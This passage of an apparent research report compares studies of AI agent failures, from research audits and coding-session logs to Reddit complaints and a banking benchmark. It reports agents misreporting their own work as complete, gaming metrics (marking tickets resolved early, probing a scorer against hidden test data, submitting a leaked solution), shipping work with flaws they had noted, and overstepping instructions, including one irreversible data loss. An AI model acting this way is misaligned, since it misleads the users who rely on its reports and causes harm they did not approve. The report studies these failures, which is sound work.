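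People can also disagree on simpler decisions. When Shah and colleagues chose their repositories, two people judged whether each one was an agent framework, library or tool. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32 at first and rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and tightened the criteria.

ChatSee has 157 categories, more than twice as many as Li and colleagues used. Even with the same 69% agreement, coders would dispute about 20 of the 64 labels in an average category. If a company used ChatSee's figures to compare two neighboring categories, any difference it found could easily come from disagreement between coders.

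The headline comparison is safer because many disputes would be between categories in the same family and wouldn't affect the 31.1%. Random mistakes also tend to inflate small groups, because there are many more failures outside the group that coders can add to it by accident. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 failures are really hallucinations. If coders miss 30% of these and wrongly add 3% of the other 9,500, they report 350 + 285 = 635 hallucinations instead of 500.

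Kappa can't show how the coding rule affects the failure counts. Coders can agree perfectly if they all classify invented tool arguments as execution failures rather than hallucinations, so ChatSee would need to publish its rules for separating the categories as well as its agreement figures.

DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model that reviewed all of Li and colleagues' records, agreed with the human labels for GitHub failure types at a kappa of 0.81, higher than the 0.65 between two people. The model may be good at labeling failures, but automated tools, including a language model, had also suggested candidate labels, which could have made the human labels more like the model's.

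### MAST and the failures it leaves out

A taxonomy also determines which failures anyone can count. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, focuses on groups of agents that work together. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) report in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* that it came from an analysis of more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. Its 14 failure modes cover system design, communication between agents, and checks on the result.

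Li and colleagues matched their 65 types to these modes and found that 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from papers fell into types with no MAST counterpart. All 14 MAST modes had a counterpart in their taxonomy. The 63% is approximate, because when they read 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, while the type matching had implied 33. They were comparing MAST with their own taxonomy, and they acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

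Sorting the GitHub failures with MAST and dropping those that didn't fit would leave about 440. A failure type with 44 cases would then rise from 3.7% of the total to 10%, even though the agents hadn't changed.

Li and colleagues' taxonomy has wide coverage by comparison. They applied it, unchanged, to 69 failures from 12 later papers, published between July 2025 and September 2026, and 68 of the failures fit. But the taxonomy includes general codes for failures without a clear detailed cause, which make a fit easier.

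Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 traces from an agent that diagnosed problems in business IT systems. The agent ran on three models, all now at least nine months old. Failed traces contained an average of 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. It is unclear whether ChatSee counts whole conversations or separate faults within them. If it counts separate faults, its 10,000 failures could have come from about 3,800 conversations at the lowest average, or about 1,900 at the highest.

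Some of the failure modes were also common in successful runs. Kimi K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, which makes sense because an engineer would also check a server several times to see whether a repair had held. Anyone who looked only at its failed runs might have blamed the repetition, and readers of ChatSee's collection could make the same mistake because it contains only failures. Poor verification of the result was a worse sign, since with Gemini 3 Flash it was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones, although Sebin and colleagues list it as fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

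## Research agents, where reasoning faults outnumber execution faults

Failed tools and actions dominate the GitHub records, but developers mostly report failures they can see. The mix of faults is different when someone examines everything an agent produced, including work that ran without an error. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out whole research projects. Only 7.9% of the faults they counted were engineering faults, such as crashes and unreadable files. Most of the others were reasoning faults, such as tests that could not fail and conclusions that the results didn't support.

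### How the audit worked

The audit, published in August 2026, used 100 tasks built from scientific papers in seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and geophysics. Each task described what researchers knew and what remained unresolved, but withheld the paper's conclusion. Seventy tasks were open-ended, so the agent had no score to track its progress. The other 30 had a measurable target.

Eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7 Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5 mini in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. The agents worked without human help for up to four hours. They planned a study, wrote and ran code, analyzed the results, wrote a paper and reviewed it.

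Experts built the taxonomy by reading complete runs and grouping the faults they saw into 45 patterns. Claude Opus 5 then examined all 800 runs as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's work). It could open each agent's code, data and logs and rerun calculations. It wrote up every problem it found, with evidence, and a second pass matched each problem to one pattern or to none. Each pattern counted at most once per run, however often it appeared.

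Access to the files improved the judge's agreement with experts. On 50 runs labeled by three experts, its kappa for patterns was 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that saw only the transcript. About 85% of the judge's hits matched the experts' labels. If that rate held for all 800 runs, roughly 1,860 hits would be doubtful, more than the entire engineering total. But even if every doubtful hit belonged under engineering, that category's share would rise only to about 22%.

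### Where the hits fell

Fei and colleagues group the patterns under four root causes:

| Root cause | Patterns | Hits | Share of hits | Hits per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific integrity | 13 | 4,256 | 33.5% | 5.3 |
| Grounding and faithfulness | 12 | 3,944 | 31.0% | 4.9 |
| Cognitive depth | 13 | 3,510 | 27.6% | 4.4 |
| Engineering robustness | 7 | 1,002 | 7.9% | 1.3 |
| Total | 45 | 12,712 | 100% | 15.9 |

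An example of each makes the labels clearer:

- **Scientific integrity:** An agent was supposed to learn to solve an equation from training data. A file that came with the task mentioned the exact solution, so the agent submitted that formula and never read the data.
- **Grounding and faithfulness:** A report put the energy use of a slimmed-down neural network at about 596 picojoules. The agent's own data file had 1,191.4, the same as before the slimming.
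- **Cognitive depth:** An agent with six subproblems correctly identified the one that was ruining its average score. It made one failed attempt to improve it, then spent its remaining effort on a subproblem where it had already beaten the target.
- **Engineering robustness:** An otherwise sound study scored zero because two lists in its results file had no brackets.

One run can produce hits under all four causes, so the 33.5% doesn't mean that a third of the tasks failed for lack of integrity. Some hits also come from tasks that didn't fail. One Claude Opus 4.8 run received full marks from the automatic scorer, although the agent had written in its own review that its main comparison was partly circular.

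Engineering faults also look more common when counted by run. Code errors and numerical instability affected 206 runs (26%), and broken or missing deliverables affected 201 (25%), although the two patterns together make up 3.2% of the hits. A bank would be unlikely to accept an agent that delivered broken work in a quarter of its runs.

The number of patterns also affects the shares. Engineering has seven of the 45 patterns, so it would get 15.6% of the hits if all patterns were equally common. Its actual share is about half that, so its small number of patterns explains only part of the result.

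The judge also had a quota. An automatic checker normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than 28 problems and made the judge look for more. Even a nearly sound study would end up with a long list of problems, so 15.9 hits per run is a poor measure of the research's quality. The quota doesn't obviously favor reasoning faults, because it required at least ten problems from the execution stage, more than from any other. Only 14.1% of the hits fell in that stage, compared with 77.3% of Li and colleagues' GitHub failures. Most of the execution-stage hits were for circular tests or for code that didn't match the stated method, faults that Fei and colleagues don't class as engineering.

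### How rare invented evidence is

The pattern closest to the everyday meaning of hallucination covers made-up citations and data of unknown origin. Each system made 100 runs, and the number with this fault ranged from 13 for GLM-5.2 to 61 for GPT-5 mini.

Two other patterns cover fabricated results and fabricated methods or citations in the final report. Together, the three patterns account for 648 hits, or 5.1% of the total, in line with ChatSee's figure of under 10%. Engineering faults account for more, at 1,002 hits, so the audit agrees with ChatSee on the narrow comparison between invented evidence and engineering faults.

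This ranking depends on a single pattern, though. In 577 runs, the code used a different method from the one the agent claimed. One report described an advanced calculation in gravitational physics, while the code used a formula the agent had written by hand. Such a mismatch is arguably both a hallucination, because the report described work that never happened, and an execution failure, because the agent skipped a required step. Fei and colleagues classify it under grounding.

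| Where the 577 hits go | Hallucination | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither group | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Hallucination | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Execution | 5.1% | 12.4% |

Invented evidence makes up about a sixth of the grounding category. Nearly two-thirds is unsupported claims, including those 577 hits. The others are conclusions that don't follow from the method, experiments that don't test the hypothesis, side effects of the code presented as discoveries, and claims that nobody can trace to a run. Counting all of these as hallucinations would raise the hallucination share to 24.9%. The rest of the category is mostly background research that the agent found but didn't use, citations that don't support the sentence they appear in, and right answers reached for the wrong reasons.

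Claude Opus 4.8 also had far fewer hits for invented evidence than GPT-5 mini (34 against 133), but nearly as many for unsupported claims (288 against 298). A better model may therefore invent less evidence and still draw conclusions that its results don't support. This gives some support to ChatSee's view that better models alone won't solve the problem.

### Flaws that agents found and left in place

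The most common pattern in the audit, found in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), is that the agent identifies a severe flaw in its own work and delivers the work without fixing it.

In one run, the agent had to test whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a deep neural network. It downloaded real energy data, trained both kinds of model, and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The arithmetic was right, but the neural network had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agent itself noted that values above 0.6 were typical.

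In its review, the agent wrote that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable." It could have retrained the network, or used one line of code to add a comparison with a forecast that repeats the latest value, but it did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4%.

Fei and colleagues put this case in a separate pattern, in which the agent acknowledges counterevidence and then ignores it. That pattern has 486 hits. Another pattern, fatal flaws that the final review missed, has 502. The three patterns together make up 13.0% of all hits.

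The instructions probably contributed to the 82.5%. They told each agent to finish its report, reread it as a skeptical reviewer, and append a review naming the weakest point. They didn't tell it to revise the report afterward, although the conclusion template asked for honest hedging if the evidence was weak. The judge was told to give no credit for flaws that an agent named but didn't fix, so it is unsurprising that there were many of them.

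Still, the systems that reviewed their work more carefully didn't fix the flaws they found much more often. The judge found superficial reviews in 18 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs and 60 of GPT-5 mini's, but the two systems left known flaws unfixed in 84 and 87 runs, respectively. Gemini 3.5 Flash left known flaws unfixed in the fewest runs, 60, but its reviews were superficial in 54 runs, so it may have found fewer flaws to fix. Fei and colleagues treat all the cognitive-depth figures, including the 82.5%, as less certain than the others because those figures depend on a judgment about the agent's reasoning.

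They attribute the problem to the models because it recurs in all eight systems. But the audit can't really separate the effects of the models from those of their setup, because each model ran in only one harness and all eight systems had to produce the same kind of report, with no outside check on it.

Fei and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software could block a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a design of this kind, in which a separate evaluator grades the work as pass, partial or fail without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Anything short of a pass leads to a diagnosis, a revision or a new run. The forecasting study should not have passed such a check, given what its author had written about it.

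A little evidence suggests that agents revise when the process calls for it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five drafts by research agents and reproduced all the reported numbers. The most serious of its 40 findings concerned interpretation. For example, one agent had written a rule for when to qualify its claim, then left the qualification out of the abstract. When revising, the agents adopted 29 findings fully and 11 partly. Nobody reviewed the final versions, so it is unclear how many of the changes fixed the problem.

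An outside check also needs good records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested audit agents on 50 research claims from each of three systems, including its own. The audit agents were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records, which track where each result came from, than with the other two systems' records.

### Why the audit and ChatSee's collection differ

ChatSee emphasizes failures to act, escalate and finish, while the audit mostly found faults in reasoning, possibly because the agents do different work. A research agent, unlike one that freezes bank cards, chooses its own hypothesis, data and measure of success, and it can get any of these wrong. Circular tests, unsuitable metrics, hypotheses that nothing could disprove, and reasoning backward from a desired conclusion account for 1,768 hits (13.9%), and they have almost no counterpart in a simple transaction. The research agents also had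 no person to hand a case to, so the audit could not have found any escalation failures.

Tarre (2026) reports in *ChatSee warns of AI failures beyond hallucinations* that ChatSee's results also vary with the type of work. Failures in financial services clustered around escalation and governance, while technology and telecom companies had more trouble with execution and unfinished workflows. In healthcare and insurance, more failures involved lost context or guidance on sensitive policies.

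The audit could provide a partial test by comparing its open-ended tasks with those that had a target, which are somewhat closer to business work. The comparison would be rough, because the published counts combine the two kinds of task, which cover different mixes of fields. Some agents still used unsound methods when they had a target. One called the scoring service 128 times to find the cutoffs that scored best on the hidden test data.

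The other explanation is that the categories differ, and relabeling the audit's hits shows roughly how much this matters. Adding the 577 mismatches between code and method and the 129 cases of giving up early to the engineering category produces 1,708 execution failures, or 13.4% of the hits. If ChatSee would also count the three patterns of missed or ignored flaws as resolution failures, since the agent closed the case with the problem unsolved, the combined share rises to 26.4%, more than three times the original 7.9%. Even this generous relabeling leaves nearly three-quarters of the hits in other categories, so the difference in categories can't explain the whole contrast.

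Some of the remaining difference may come from how each side found its failures. The judge searched every run for faults, whether or not anyone had complained. According to Tarre, ChatSee drew on public incident reports, failures reported by users and developers, open-source agent traces, datasets, interaction logs, observations of live systems and its own research. If a bank's agent rejects a loan application for a bad reason but completes every step, the applicant may never find out, and the case may never enter a collection like ChatSee's.

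A fairer comparison would apply the same file-by-file audit to a random sample of business cases, including those that looked successful. If reasoning faults still made up the large majority, the contrast would come more from how ChatSee found and labeled failures than from the difference between research and business.

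## What goes wrong in coding sessions and in users' own reports

The research audit also found faults that nobody had complained about. Two other studies from 2026 examined complaints, one in logs of real coding sessions and the other in Reddit posts. Developers in the coding sessions objected most often to agents that broke an explicit instruction, while Reddit users complained most about agents that kept running without making progress. Both studies also found many cases of agents misreporting their own work. Whether those cases count as hallucinations or execution failures can change which category is larger.

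### Where the coding sessions came from

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 GitHub repositories. About three-fifths took place in code editors with a built-in assistant, such as Cursor, and the rest at the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

Most of the sessions (14,789) come from SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's chats with an agent as files in the project, so the chats can become public if the developer publishes the project. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had already studied a smaller set of SpecStory chats. In that set, 67.3% of the repositories had a single contributor, and the median repository had 15 commits (saved changes) over four active days. These are mostly small personal projects, very different from a bank's software.

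The other 5,785 sessions come from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which draws on logs from developers who had installed a recording tool called Entire and agreed to share them. These developers are early adopters. In the larger September 2026 release, about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own repository.

SWE-chat also misses some of the worst sessions. Entire links each log to a commit, so a developer who gives up and throws away all the agent's work may leave no log. A language model scored the recorded sessions for success on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if abandoned sessions, scored at zero, made up 20% of the total.

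### How the researchers found the failures

Tang and colleagues counted "misalignment" only when the developer visibly pushed back, for example by repeating an instruction or reporting that something was broken. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quoted messages didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

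The second pass probably removed some real execution failures. About 4,900 of the discarded episodes involved a claim that the agent hadn't done what the developer asked, which nobody could confirm because the chat log might not have included all the agent's tool calls. Discarding these episodes was reasonable, but the bank customer's problem was also a missing action.

The pushback rule also likely undercounts faulty code relative to ignored instructions. A developer who spots a small bug may fix it without mentioning it, but will probably repeat an instruction that the agent ignored.

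Most pushback isn't counted as an episode. In SWE-chat, developers using Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts, while Tang and colleagues found only about one episode per 20 developer messages in command-line sessions. They kept only clear breakdowns, and one episode can include several corrections. With a looser standard, they would have counted many more failures in the same chats.

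### What developers objected to

Tang and colleagues coded each episode in four ways: its symptom (what the agent did wrong), its cause, its outcome and its resolution. GPT-5.4 assigned the codes, and on a sample of 100 episodes it matched the experts' codes 82% of the time on average. An episode can have more than one symptom, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Symptom | All episodes | In editors | At the command line |
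| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

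One agent broke a developer's instruction to make a minimal change that would let a single database column hold empty values, and instead produced a full migration workflow. Cases where the agent misreads the developer's intention are less clear-cut. For example, another developer asked whether a page of memes could be paginated, got a page that scrolled endlessly, and had to ask how to reach the next page. Vague instructions caused 44.1% of the misread requests.

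The most common cause overall, at 36.5% of episodes, is a failure to follow a clear instruction. This label describes the failure more than it explains it, because the codebook reserves it for cases where nothing else in the log explains why the agent didn't comply. Another 26.9% of episodes are labeled "cannot determine". In more than three-fifths of episodes, then, the chat doesn't show why the agent went wrong, so these sessions are weak evidence on whether better models or better surrounding software would help more.

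### Ten of ten tasks complete

In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck "task 211" item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation and the code and had run checks, and that 10 of 10 tasks were complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error, because the column `extra_ips` didn't exist. The episode has these codes:

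| What the code describes | Code | Why it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom | Misreported its own work | The agent said the feature was complete, and it failed on use |
| Cause | Cannot determine | The agent may have skipped the check, or run it on a different copy of the database |
| Outcome | Cost in effort and trust only | The false report didn't itself change the code or the database |
| Resolution | Unknown | The quoted messages end with the developer's error report |

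The symptom could also have included faulty code, since the feature didn't work. But the codebook prefers a single label, and this session was labeled for the false report. Anyone who used the faulty-code category to count unfinished work would miss this session.

The number of false reports also depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 episodes of misreported work per 100 sessions. According to Baumann and colleagues, the AI research lab Transluce found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The gap is about tenfold, though some sessions contain several episodes and overselling is probably a narrower category.

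### What the failures cost, and how they changed

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent's change to the cloud settings replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer reported that earlier user data was gone.

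The boundary between lost effort and real damage is uncertain, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts on severity in only 64% of the sample. The number of severe cases is also specific to coding, where developers can usually undo an edit to a file. A bank, by contrast, may not be able to recover a payment.

Only 9.3% of episodes have a fix visible in the chat. In 91.5% of those, the agent made the fix after the developer pushed back, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. These figures are weak evidence of how well agents catch their own mistakes, because Tang and colleagues found the episodes by looking for pushback. Their sample would rarely include an error that the agent fixed before the developer noticed.

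Command-line agents are probably a better comparison for a bank's agent than editor assistants are, because they tend to get larger jobs with less supervision. They had fewer episodes per developer message than editor assistants (0.051 against 0.132), but a larger share of their damaging episodes affected something outside the project, such as a live website (7.8% against 1.6%).

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of those episodes, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share. This looks like the shift that ChatSee describes, but the growth is in shares of episodes, not in rates per message.

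The growth in misreported work is also less certain than the growing share of broken instructions, which is statistically significant in both editor and command-line sessions. The growth in misreported work isn't significant within either type of session. Command-line sessions contain more misreports and became more common over the period, so this shift may explain part of the growth.

### Complaints on Reddit

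For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts made between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They drafted failure categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to look for categories they had missed, which brought the total to 23. GPT-5.1 then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

To count, a failure had to be something an agent did, in a specific incident, that went against the user's expectations for how it should carry out the task. Mittal and colleagues excluded general grumbling, service outages and cases where the agent simply wasn't good enough to solve a problem. The largest categories, and the smaller ones that matter most for ChatSee's finding, are:

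| Category | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept running without progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed procedure | 763 | 11.5% |
| Misreported its actions | 679 | 10.3% |
| Wasted time or money | 603 | 9.1% |
| Stopped before the task was done | 301 | 4.5% |
| Acted without asking when it should have asked | 276 | 4.2% |
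| Gave a false reference | 52 | 0.8% |

In one example of misreported actions, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one hadn't changed. A false reference is a citation, quotation or pointer that doesn't match its source.

Another post describes a case similar to those ChatSee studies. A company judged its customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Mittal and colleagues call this "deceptive optimization", a category that accounts for 1.9% of the failures. ChatSee would presumably call this case a resolution failure.

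Agents may invent sources more often than the 0.8% for false references suggests, because users have to open a citation to find out that it is wrong. They will notice an agent that runs for hours, because it uses up their usage limit. The study also leaves out ordinary chatbots, which give wrong answers without carrying out a task.

People post when something has annoyed or surprised them, and these communities lean heavily toward coding. One of them, r/ClaudeAI, supplied 46% of the posts with failures. The mix of failures also varies by community. People who run models on their own computers complained more about endless running, so choosing different communities would have changed the share of each type of failure.

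GPT-5.1 also found only 66% of the failures in 95 posts that two researchers had labeled, though 95% of the labels it assigned were correct. It may have missed a larger share across all the posts, because it had already flagged most of those 95.

The share of broken instructions rose in the study of coding sessions, but in the Reddit study the group that includes broken instructions and departures from a plan fell from 31.4% of failures to 20.7%. Developers may have stopped posting about a familiar problem while still correcting it in their chats, but the data can't confirm that.

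### How serious and how noticeable the failures are

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. Each person read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories, said whether they had encountered each kind of failure, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious and noticeable it was.

How often people had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03). For example, 15 of 17 people had seen an agent give in to a user's mistaken opinion, but this made up only 1.4% of the Reddit failures. This is direct evidence that a failure's share of complaints can be a poor guide to how often users run into it, which matters for ChatSee because its sources include failures reported by users.

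On average, respondents rated bypassing security controls (4.24) and exposing information (4.14) as the most serious problems. Stopping too early averaged only 2.35. These respondents could see that the work was unfinished and restart the agent, which a bank customer can't do, so the low rating may not contradict ChatSee's emphasis on unfinished cases.

Failures that people considered more serious were generally harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. Respondents considered misreported actions both serious and hard to notice. This is plausible, since a user who believes the report has no reason to check.

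Part of that correlation may come from people rating failures they had only imagined, though. People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Only one of the 14 people who rated information exposure had experienced it, so its high score comes almost entirely from how bad the others imagined it would be.

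### Counting misreported actions both ways

In one of the survey's scenarios, a user asks GitHub Copilot to create a file and replace a paragraph in three others. Copilot reports that it has done everything, but the new file is empty and the other three haven't changed. The report is false and the work is missing, so a reviewer could call this a hallucination or an execution failure.

Researchers classify such cases differently. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) defines "execution hallucinations" as claims to have completed steps that the agent didn't carry out, which is consistent with the labels in *Agent-Diff*. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) also counts actions as hallucinations if they are unfaithful to the agent's context, even if the agent says nothing false. Under that definition, many execution failures would be hallucinations, as they are in AgentHallu.

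For each of their categories, Mittal and colleagues searched for the terms that researchers use. They found terms such as "tool hallucination" and "citation hallucination" for false claims about files, tools and references, and found "dishonesty" and "false success" for misreported actions.

The Copilot example could be called an execution failure because the user still has four files to fix, and would find the problem by checking the files rather than by looking up facts. But the false report stops the user from checking, which is a reason to call it a hallucination. The category also includes agents that did the work but misdescribed how they did it, and those cases aren't execution failures.

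The Reddit counts make it possible to try both. Without misreported actions, the hallucination group below has 469 failures, all false claims about files, tools or references. The narrow execution group has 1,064 failures, in which the agent departed from procedure or stopped a task too early. The broad group adds the 863 cases where the agent broke an instruction, sometimes by skipping a step such as running tests first.

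| Where the 679 misreported actions go | Hallucinations | Execution failures, narrow | Execution failures, broad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations | 17.3% | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Execution failures | 7.1% | 26.3% | 39.3% |
| Both | 17.3% | 26.3% | 39.3% |

With the narrow group, hallucinations slightly outnumber execution failures if misreported actions count as hallucinations, but execution failures lead by almost four to one if those count as execution failures instead. With the broad group, execution failures lead either way. ChatSee's ranking therefore holds in most versions, but the hallucination share is below 10% only if misreported actions count solely as execution failures.

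The result is similar in the coding sessions, where the ranking depends on how misreported work is classified. If it counts as hallucination, hallucinations lead with at least 22.6%, against at most 20.7% for faulty code and malformed commands combined. If it counts as an execution failure, execution failures lead, since the closest remaining category to hallucination is misdiagnosing the project, at 11.6%. Counting broken instructions (38.3%) as execution failures again puts execution failures ahead under either classification.

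## Banking agents that decide correctly and leave the work unfinished

Complaints from developers and Reddit users show that an agent's work went wrong, but seldom whether the agent knew what it should have done. That distinction matters in ChatSee's banking example, where an agent responds politely to a report of suspicious activity but never passes it to a person. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark published in October, graded each agent's main decision separately from the actions that should have followed it. Agents made 574 correct decisions but didn't complete all the required actions for 173 of them (30%). They also made 226 wrong decisions, so the benchmark confirms that the kind of failure ChatSee describes occurs, but not that it is the most common kind.

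### Two simulated banks

Bank-World has 50 tasks set in two invented banks, Ashbrook and Ridgeline. Each bank has customer and account records, transaction histories, agreements, policies and correspondence. Agents use tools to search this material, post transactions, update records and send messages. They usually have to combine several sources, since an account balance alone doesn't show whether the money is available for a particular payment. The median reference solution for an Ashbrook task opens 15 documents and makes 33 tool calls.

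The 25 Ashbrook tasks are single-turn, so the agent gets one assignment and no further messages from the user. In the 25 Ridgeline tasks, the agent assists Marcus Tan, a relationship manager played by a language model. Marcus can supply missing information, change his instructions partway through, and approve or deny requests. Bank policy requires approval for some payments, and the agent must check that it has that approval before moving the money.

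Rupawalla tested Grok 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each model attempted every task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in all, half of them single-turn.

Every single-turn task has two mandatory criteria, and an attempt that fails either one scores zero. The first covers the main decision, such as how much a customer is owed or which receipts lack proof. The second covers the required actions, such as posting the payment or opening a follow-up request. Software checks the bank's records for those actions, and GPT-6.1 Sol grades anything that requires interpretation.

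Sol therefore graded its own attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded all of them and agreed with Sol on 97.0% of the single-turn criteria that a model had to assess. Opus also scored Sol's single-turn attempts slightly higher on average than Sol did (0.645 against 0.638), so there is no sign that Sol favored itself.

### Correct decisions and completed work

The 800 single-turn attempts divide as follows:

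| Model | Correct and complete | Correct but incomplete | Wrong but complete | Wrong and incomplete | Correct decisions left incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 105 | 40 | 1 | 54 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88 | 39 | 2 | 71 | 31% |
| Grok 4.7 | 79 | 48 | 7 | 66 | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 129 | 46 | 4 | 21 | 26% |
| Total | 401 | 173 | 14 | 212 | 30% |

The last column is the share of correct decisions where the work was left incomplete, which for the total is 173 / (401 + 173). The four models range from 26% to 38%, but their order could easily change with a different set of 25 tasks.

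Of the 401 complete attempts, only 339 passed every criterion; the others had lesser faults. In 31 of 32 attempts at an equipment-financing task, agents replaced a review note and left out its statement that the supporting materials were already attached for a colleague's decision.

ChatSee counts only failures, so the comparable figures here cover the 399 attempts that failed a mandatory criterion. In 43% of them the agent decided correctly but left work unfinished, and in the other 57% it made the wrong decision. Sol is the exception, with correct decisions but unfinished work in 46 of its 71 failures (65%). It left only slightly more correct decisions unfinished than Gemini or Opus did, but its share is high because it made only 25 wrong decisions, compared with 55 to 73 for the other models.

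This somewhat supports ChatSee's account of how failures are shifting, since unfinished work may make up a larger share of failures as models get better at deciding. But one model on 25 tasks can't establish a trend.

Some of the 226 wrong decisions also look like execution failures. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two merchant returns, less processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, agents deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. In 23 of these, the customer ended up $344.20 short. The graders rejected the main decision in all of Gemini's and Grok's attempts at this task, including 11 where the only error in the payments was the double charge. If those 11 were counted as correct decisions with faulty execution, wrong decisions would still outnumber execution failures, 215 to 184.

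### Where the work stops in one task

A compliance task called McBride source of funds shows the gap most clearly. The agent has to work out which of a customer's receipts have evidence of where the money came from, then make sure the bank follows up on the others. In 30 of 32 attempts the agent sorted the receipts correctly, but only one attempt, by Grok, completed the task. That attempt went through these steps:

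1. It separated the receipts with evidence from the unresolved ones.
2. It found the identifiers for the customer and for the draft record, which are different, and updated the draft.
3. It read the workflow identifier that the system returned after the update.
4. It opened the follow-up requirements and linked them to that workflow.

The other 29 got the first step right but failed at a later step. In the attempts that Rupawalla inspected, agents confused the two identifiers, never updated the draft, or created follow-ups without the link. In a real bank, an employee opening the customer's workflow might then find no request for the missing evidence, even though the agent had correctly identified what was missing. An unlinked follow-up is a smaller failure than no follow-up, since someone might still find it, but the benchmark counts both as incomplete.

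Four models from four companies failed at the same few steps, which suggests the bank's software was part of the problem. A form that filled in the workflow identifier automatically would prevent one of the mistakes without changing the models.

Clearer instructions might also help. Rupawalla ran a pilot of 16 attempts on two tasks, including Mercer custody recovery, which had 29 correct but incomplete attempts in the main test. Some prompts listed the outcomes the task required, but not the amounts or tool steps. In the Mercer task, agents completed the follow-up item in all four runs with the list and in none of the four without it. The financial assessment was correct in every run. Four runs of each kind are very few, but they suggest that some agents treat the answer as the whole job. A bank could put such a list in its agent's instructions if it knew in advance what follow-up each kind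 of case needs.

These two tasks and a third, in which the agent corrects the reasons for a credit refusal, account for 83 of the 173 incomplete cases. The other 90 come from 16 tasks, and six tasks had none. Without the three tasks that had the most incomplete cases, the share of correct decisions left incomplete would fall from 30% to about 19%. The 30% is therefore specific to this set of tasks and isn't a reliable estimate for a bank's own agent.

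The work is also simulated. Language models, including some of those tested, helped write the tasks, and Rupawalla lists input from banking practitioners and real bank records as future work. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, because the tasks and full traces are private to keep them out of models' training data. But unlike ChatSee's public summaries, the paper reports results for every task and includes the attempts that succeeded.

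### Misused facts and revised instructions

Many agents found the right information and then used it wrongly. In one task, three business partners with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% were dividing $40,000 in cash, $19,000 in securities and a $275 debt that nobody had yet paid. The debt belonged to a partner named Ava, who had also received $7,000 of the securities. The assets were worth $59,275 in total, so the cash due to Ava was:

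0.40 × $59,275 − $7,000 − $275 = $16,435

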